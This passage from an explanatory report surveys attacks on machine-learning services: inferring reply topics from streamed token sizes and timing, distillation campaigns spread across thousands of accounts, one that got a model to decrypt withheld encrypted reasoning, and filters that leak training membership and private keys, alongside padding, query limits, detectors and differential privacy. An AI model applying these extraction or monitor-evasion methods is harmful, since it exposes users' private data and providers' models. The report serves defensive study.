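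Padding every message to the same size would hide the text's length, but not the number of messages or their timing. On some services these are enough to reveal something about the content. Zhang and colleagues had classifiers choose among ten diseases or ten types of contract clause using only the number of tokens that arrived together. On DeepSeek's website, the classifiers were right 73% of the time for the diseases and 55% for the clauses. For GPT-4o they were right 10% to 11% of the time, no better than guessing. DeepSeek's models can produce several tokens in one step, and the number depends on the text, much as with speculative decoding, whereas OpenAI's API sent exactly two tokens in 98% of its messages.

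Padding is also a weak defence for teams of agents. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every measurement based on size, the classifier still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time from the timing of the agents' traffic.

Batching worked far better on most of the other models than on GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or concluded that batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk, but they could not explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. Their test simulated batching by merging recorded packets. Alibaba's Qwen models actually sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% on them, so a provider would need to test its own service.

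Dummy packets also had mixed results. They reduced the score of an attack based on packet sizes from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini, but made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In NetEcho's tests, adding up to 20% more packets had little effect in most set-ups, while doubling the number of packets cut topic recognition from about 90% in most cases to between 12% and 39%. A service therefore seems to need a lot of dummy traffic to get much protection. Dummy packets don't delay real tokens, unlike batching or the fixed schedule of constant-time serving.

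### Is the remaining risk practical?

Microsoft says that padding on its Azure service has reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. The attack still scored 92.9% with padding, but a score in that range can go with very poor precision. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against the same model on Azure without padding, and its projected precision was 1.5% when it caught a fifth of the targets. At that precision, an observer scanning everybody's traffic would flag about 65 innocent conversations for each real target.

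This comparison is rough because the unpadded model scored 97.5% in one experiment and at most 93.4% in the other, a difference almost as large as the effect of the padding. McDonald and Bar Or did not publish a projected precision for padded traffic, and they limited their judgement to current attack techniques. Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it employs the researchers and owns the service.

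NetEcho did not attack a service that padded its messages all the way to the user, so it does not directly contradict Microsoft. Its results for GPT-4o without token lengths support the idea that padding can be enough. But they also show that the same padding would leave a clear signal on DeepSeek, and that it does not protect someone using an application that streams the text again without padding. Microsoft's conclusion is reasonable for mass surveillance of direct connections to Azure. It is much less certain for an observer who follows one person over many conversations, which none of these studies tested.

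### Which providers pad their traffic

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. Some declined to make changes and others never answered, but the paper does not name them. The table combines McDonald and Bar Or's account with the companies' statements and observations by Zhang and colleagues.

| Provider | Protection | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random padding for models it hosts and for replies it relays from other providers | March 2024 |
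| OpenAI | Random padding on the API; padding and batching on ChatGPT | API: August 2025 |
| xAI | A fix, with no published details | August 2025 |
| Mistral | Random padding | September 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | Random padding | October 2025 |
| Anthropic and Google | Padding and batching on their chat websites; batching on their APIs | Reported October 2025 |
| DeepSeek | None on its chat website; batches of one to three tokens on its API | Reported October 2025 |

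Zhang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad its API. However, OpenAI's developer documentation describes padding as the default, and its *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes the same default for OpenAI's other main text interface. The researchers may have collected their traffic before padding became the default. Developers can turn it off to save data if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

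The entries for Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek are more than a year old, and those companies may have changed their services since. A developer can check a service by recording the traffic of a few known replies and comparing packet sizes with token lengths.

Users can do less to protect themselves, but Microsoft suggests avoiding sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, using a VPN, and choosing services that pad their traffic or don't stream. A VPN hides from the local network which service a person is contacting, but it doesn't necessarily change the pattern of packet sizes. With streaming off, an observer can see the total size of the reply and the time it took, but not the sequence of token lengths and delays.

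## Query limits, query monitoring and formal privacy guarantees

Many attacks on models and their training data take thousands or millions of queries, so a service can cap the number each customer sends or watch for suspicious patterns. An owner can also train the model so that no number of queries reveals much about any one training record.

### How long an attack takes under a limit

Suppose a service limits each account to 60 queries a minute or, much more strictly, to 1,000 a day. The table shows how long several attacks would take a client who used one account's full allowance under each limit, and how long they would take with 25,000 accounts under the stricter limit.

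| Attack | Queries | 60 a minute | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a day, 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a logistic regression | 41 | 41 seconds | Same day | Same day |
| Check one record, using labels only | 2,500 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Same day |
| Copy a small neural network, using labels only | 108,200 | 30 hours | 108 days | Same day |
| Check 240 texts by sampling words | 240,000 | 2.8 days | 240 days | Same day |
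| Check 10,000 records, using labels only | 25 million | 289 days | 68 years | 1 day |
| Recover GPT-2's whole vocabulary | 820 million | 26 years | 2,200 years | 33 days |

A query limit on each account can stop bulk attacks, but not an attack on one record or one small model, which needs fewer queries. The service cannot set the limit much lower, because an honest business may need to classify a million photographs a day. Limits also do little against a co-tenant who needs only one query to confirm a suspicion, or against a network observer, who queries the service only to practise the attack.

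The last row comes from *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023). A language model can process only a certain number of tokens at once, and some systems cut off the start of a prompt that is too long. The researchers began a prompt by stating that their favourite colour was red, filled the middle with copies of a test string, and ended by asking for the colour. The model answered correctly if the string was a single token, because the whole prompt fitted. If the string was two tokens, the copies took up twice the space, so the system cut off the statement about the colour.

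The recovered vocabulary included Reddit usernames that had probably appeared often in the training data. A vocabulary built from medical records could contain more sensitive words. Someone who only wants to know how a model splits a particular text needs far fewer queries, about 30,000 per megabyte. At 60 queries a minute, each megabyte would take just over eight hours.

### One party with thousands of accounts

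Per-account query limits rely on the assumption that each party has one account. Reports from commercial services in 2026 show that this assumption can fail badly. The reports concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This copies the model's behaviour without recovering its parameters. Distillation is a standard technique, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

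In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic made the same accusation against Alibaba. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a campaign against its models.

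| Campaign | Queries | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25, 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not have affected the average account in the Alibaba campaign. To cut that campaign by 90%, Anthropic would have had to limit every customer to two or three queries a day. Some accounts were busier, however. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot across "hundreds" of accounts, or an average of more than 3,400 per account. A limit on each account's total queries might have caught some of those.

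Anthropic describes resellers that spread their customers' requests across large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. A query limit still makes attacks harder if each new account needs a separate phone number, payment card or identity check. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types it says attackers exploited most often.

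The campaign against OpenAI exploited a flaw that query limits would not have fixed. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before answering, and the company withholds this text because it could help a competitor train a model. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they got the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI banned the accounts and also fixed the flaw, so encrypted reasoning from one conversation no longer works in another. Unlike the bans, the fix applies no matter how many accounts an attacker has, and OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28.

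### Disputed accusations

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) lists the four companies above and two more, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies allege that the six extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also describe software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

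The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry had said in July that many American companies also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

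The developers have said much less. Alibaba did not respond to questions, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one reason for the developers' progress, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The same article cites public evidence of some distillation. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper does not establish that Alibaba ran 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working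 for Moonshot, but Johnson points out that it gave no technical evidence. Researchers had already objected to the lack of evidence for US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Their claims about which companies were responsible therefore deserve more caution than the numbers of accounts they reported. Those numbers matter more for judging a per-account limit, because the limit fails in the same way whoever controls the accounts.

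### Looking for suspicious patterns

A service can study what a customer asks as well as how often. PRADA, a 2019 detector, does this for classifiers by measuring the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one that received the same label. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks create new inputs by slightly changing old ones, which produces too many short distances. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances differ too much from the expected curve.

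The PRADA paper reported that its detector caught all the earlier extraction attacks without false alarms, but those attacks had not tried to avoid it. An attacker who copies a model with ordinary photographs produces more natural distances between queries, and can hide unusual queries among harmless ones. The attacker can also divide the queries among accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues observed that none of the existing extraction detectors combined queries from different users, so using several accounts would work against all of them.

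Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. For example, it says that one prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest a common purpose. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

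These cases show that detection can work, but we don't know how many campaigns Anthropic missed or how many honest customers it flagged. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to one distiller. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 22,500 of the distiller's accounts and 99,750 innocent ones, so only about 18% of the flagged accounts would be the distiller's. Resellers make detection harder because they mix distillation requests with unrelated ones from other customers.

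The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the replies sent to suspected distillers, to make the replies less useful as training data. False alarms matter more with this approach, because an innocent customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out and so can't complain as a banned customer could. The agencies also report that distillers have tools for checking the quality of replies and detecting such countermeasures.

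### Query histories that expose other users

A detector has to compare queries from different customers to recognize an attack spread over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that this can let one customer learn what another has sent.

Some attackers send a classifier many slightly altered images to find one that fools it. To defend against this, a service can keep a fingerprint of every image it receives, from any user, and reject a new image if its fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one. But an attacker can use this defence to find out whether somebody has already submitted a certain photograph. The attacker submits the same photograph, and if the service rejects it, somebody has probably submitted it before.

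The researchers submitted 1,000 images to stand for other users' queries, then tested those images along with 1,000 others. The attack correctly identified which ones had been submitted earlier. With no false alarms in 1,000 attempts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, but the attack is far more reliable than most of the timing attacks and takes one query per image.

The attacker needs the image or a near copy, and learns only that somebody sent it. That can be enough if the image is a patient's scan that only one clinic holds. The attacker's own query enters the history, as it would with a prefix cache, so repeating it reveals nothing new.

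Keeping a separate history for each account prevents this leak but lets an attacker escape detection by using several accounts. The same trade-off applies to whether users should share a score in Mirage, the defence that delays replies to people guessing cached prompts.

The same problem can affect services that identify AI-written text by storing all their models' replies. If anyone can submit a passage and ask whether the model wrote it, they can check whether another user received that passage.

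### Filters that confirm what they block

Some services block replies that match their training data. The usual filter keeps a compact index of every sequence of a fixed length, such as 20 tokens, in the training set. Before the model adds a token to its reply, the filter checks whether the token would complete one of these sequences. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

A filter that blocks any 20-token sequence found in the training data reduces word-for-word copying, but it also lets the client test whether a sequence was in that data. If the model outputs the full sequence, it was not in the training data, because the filter would have blocked it. Failure to output the sequence is inconclusive, because the model may have generated another word without the filter intervening.

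Debenedetti and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by making one continuation almost certain. To test the sequence ABCD, they repeated it several times in the prompt and ended with ABC. A capable language model will nearly always continue the pattern with D. If the model does not, the filter has probably blocked D.

Researchers estimated when GitHub last collected training data for Copilot, its programming assistant, by using an optional filter that blocks output matching that data. They took code added at different dates to tqdm, a software library, and checked whether Copilot could write it with the filter on. Copilot could write all the code added after October 2021, so they inferred that GitHub had last collected training data around then. The test also classified some older code as new, so it is better at finding a cut-off date than at judging a single piece of code. The researchers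 did not know the filter's exact rules, but it probably looks for approximate matches.

In a second experiment, they used the filter to recover secrets. They built a filter for the open GPT-Neo models from the models' training data, then added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter but not to the training data. Starting from the standard header of a key file, they tested possible next tokens and continued from any that the filter seemed to block. When a wrong token led to a dead end, they went back and tried another.

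The attack recovered about 90% of the keys with an average of about 340,000 queries, which would take about four days at 60 queries a minute. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The models had never trained on the keys, so the leak came entirely from the filter.

For a private key, the filter can therefore be worse than no filter, since a model might not have memorised a key that appeared once. The owner can avoid the problem by finding and deleting keys before building either the model or the filter. For a published book, the filter may still be worthwhile because it makes copying harder. An author who suspects that a company trained on her manuscript might welcome the filter, because it would give her much clearer evidence than the membership scores do.

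### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the trained model. Imagine training a model twice, once with a certain patient's letter and once without it. Training involves randomness, so each version could produce many different models. The training is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

$$P(\text{result in } S \text{ with the letter}) \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result in } S \text{ without it}) + \delta$$

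and the same holds with the two versions exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The other number, δ, allows for rare failures, so owners normally set it well below one divided by the number of records.

The usual method for training a model with differential privacy adds noise at every step, and the owner adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to get ε for the finished model.

A membership attack classifies some results as evidence that the letter was in the training set. If S is the set of those results, the inequality becomes

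$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. The table shows what this allows at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when δ is 0.00001. The last column assumes that one candidate in ten is a member.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
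| 3 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 40% | 98% |
| 8 | Effectively no limit | 99% |

The likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of training-set members on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With differential privacy at an ε of 1, no attack could identify more than 0.27% at that rate. At an ε of 8, the formal guarantee is practically meaningless because it permits an attack that identifies almost every member, though the model may leak much less than the guarantee permits.

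The formula for the guarantee does not include the number of queries. All the replies come from the same trained model, and the guarantee covers anything an attacker could work out from that model, even with a complete copy of it. Sending queries from twenty-five thousand accounts therefore does not weaken the guarantee.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a text appears ten times in the training data and ε is 1 for each copy, the guarantee for the whole text is weaker, with an ε of about 10. The owner should therefore remove duplicates before training.

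Removing duplicates can invalidate the guarantee. An attacker who can add material to the training data, perhaps by publishing a web page, can create many images that resemble a target image more than they resemble one another. The software deletes most or all of these as duplicates if the target is in the data, but keeps them all if it is absent. The target therefore determines whether hundreds of other records enter the training set, while ε is calculated as if each record affected only itself.

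Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 256 near-copies of one image:

| Stated ε | Actual ε, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

The researchers trained 128 models for the test, which is too few to establish such large values by counting correct and incorrect guesses. The figures presumably depend on curves fitted to the attack scores, so the exact values are less certain than the guarantee's failure. The researchers still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in causes greater harm in ordinary use. A correct guarantee would have to include the privacy loss from removing duplicates. It would also have to cover any filter built from the training data, because private training doesn't hide the keys in the filter's index.

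Training with differential privacy usually makes a model less capable. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, with a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee is strong for a letter that appears in one sequence, but much weaker for a letter that many web pages quote.

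### Adding privacy to each answer

An owner can instead train the model normally and protect privacy when it answers queries. For example, the owner can divide the training records among 100 classifiers and have them vote on each query. Each record affects only one vote, so adding a little noise to the vote count hides that record's influence. The owner keeps the individual classifiers secret.

Under differential privacy, each answer reveals a little more, so the number of queries matters. If every answer has an ε of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 10 after 1,000 answers. A more careful calculation gives about 1.6, in exchange for a slightly larger δ, because the leaks usually partly cancel out. The total keeps growing under both calculations, so the owner must eventually stop answering, add more noise or accept a weaker guarantee. Returning a stored answer to a repeated query does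 not add to the total.

The privacy budget also has to cover all customers together. If each account has its own budget, a party with 25,000 accounts can combine their answers and exceed the intended limit. For the ε values of 25 million queries to add up to no more than 1, each answer could have an ε of only 0.00000004, which would require enough noise to hide the vote counts.

Language models use up the privacy budget especially fast because each token is a separate prediction. If the system protects every token in the same way, a 500-token reply uses as much of the budget as 500 classifications. Private training uses no further budget when the model answers queries, so it is better suited to a public service that expects unlimited queries.

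### What these guarantees leave exposed

Both methods protect individual training records, but they do not hide facts that many records support, such as the link between a gene and the right dose of warfarin.

Formal privacy guarantees also do not keep the model itself secret. A client can copy a privately trained logistic regression with the same 41 queries, and can measure a language model's hidden dimension if the interface reveals enough about its logits. A client can also still distill the model by training a new one on its answers, since distillation relies on the model giving useful answers. Noisy voting makes exact copying harder but does not prevent distillation.

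The guarantee also doesn't cover other users' prompts, unless the owner later trains on them. Even if a hospital trained its chatbot with an ε of 0.1, a shared cache would still speed up the response when a stranger correctly guessed the diagnosis in a patient's prompt.
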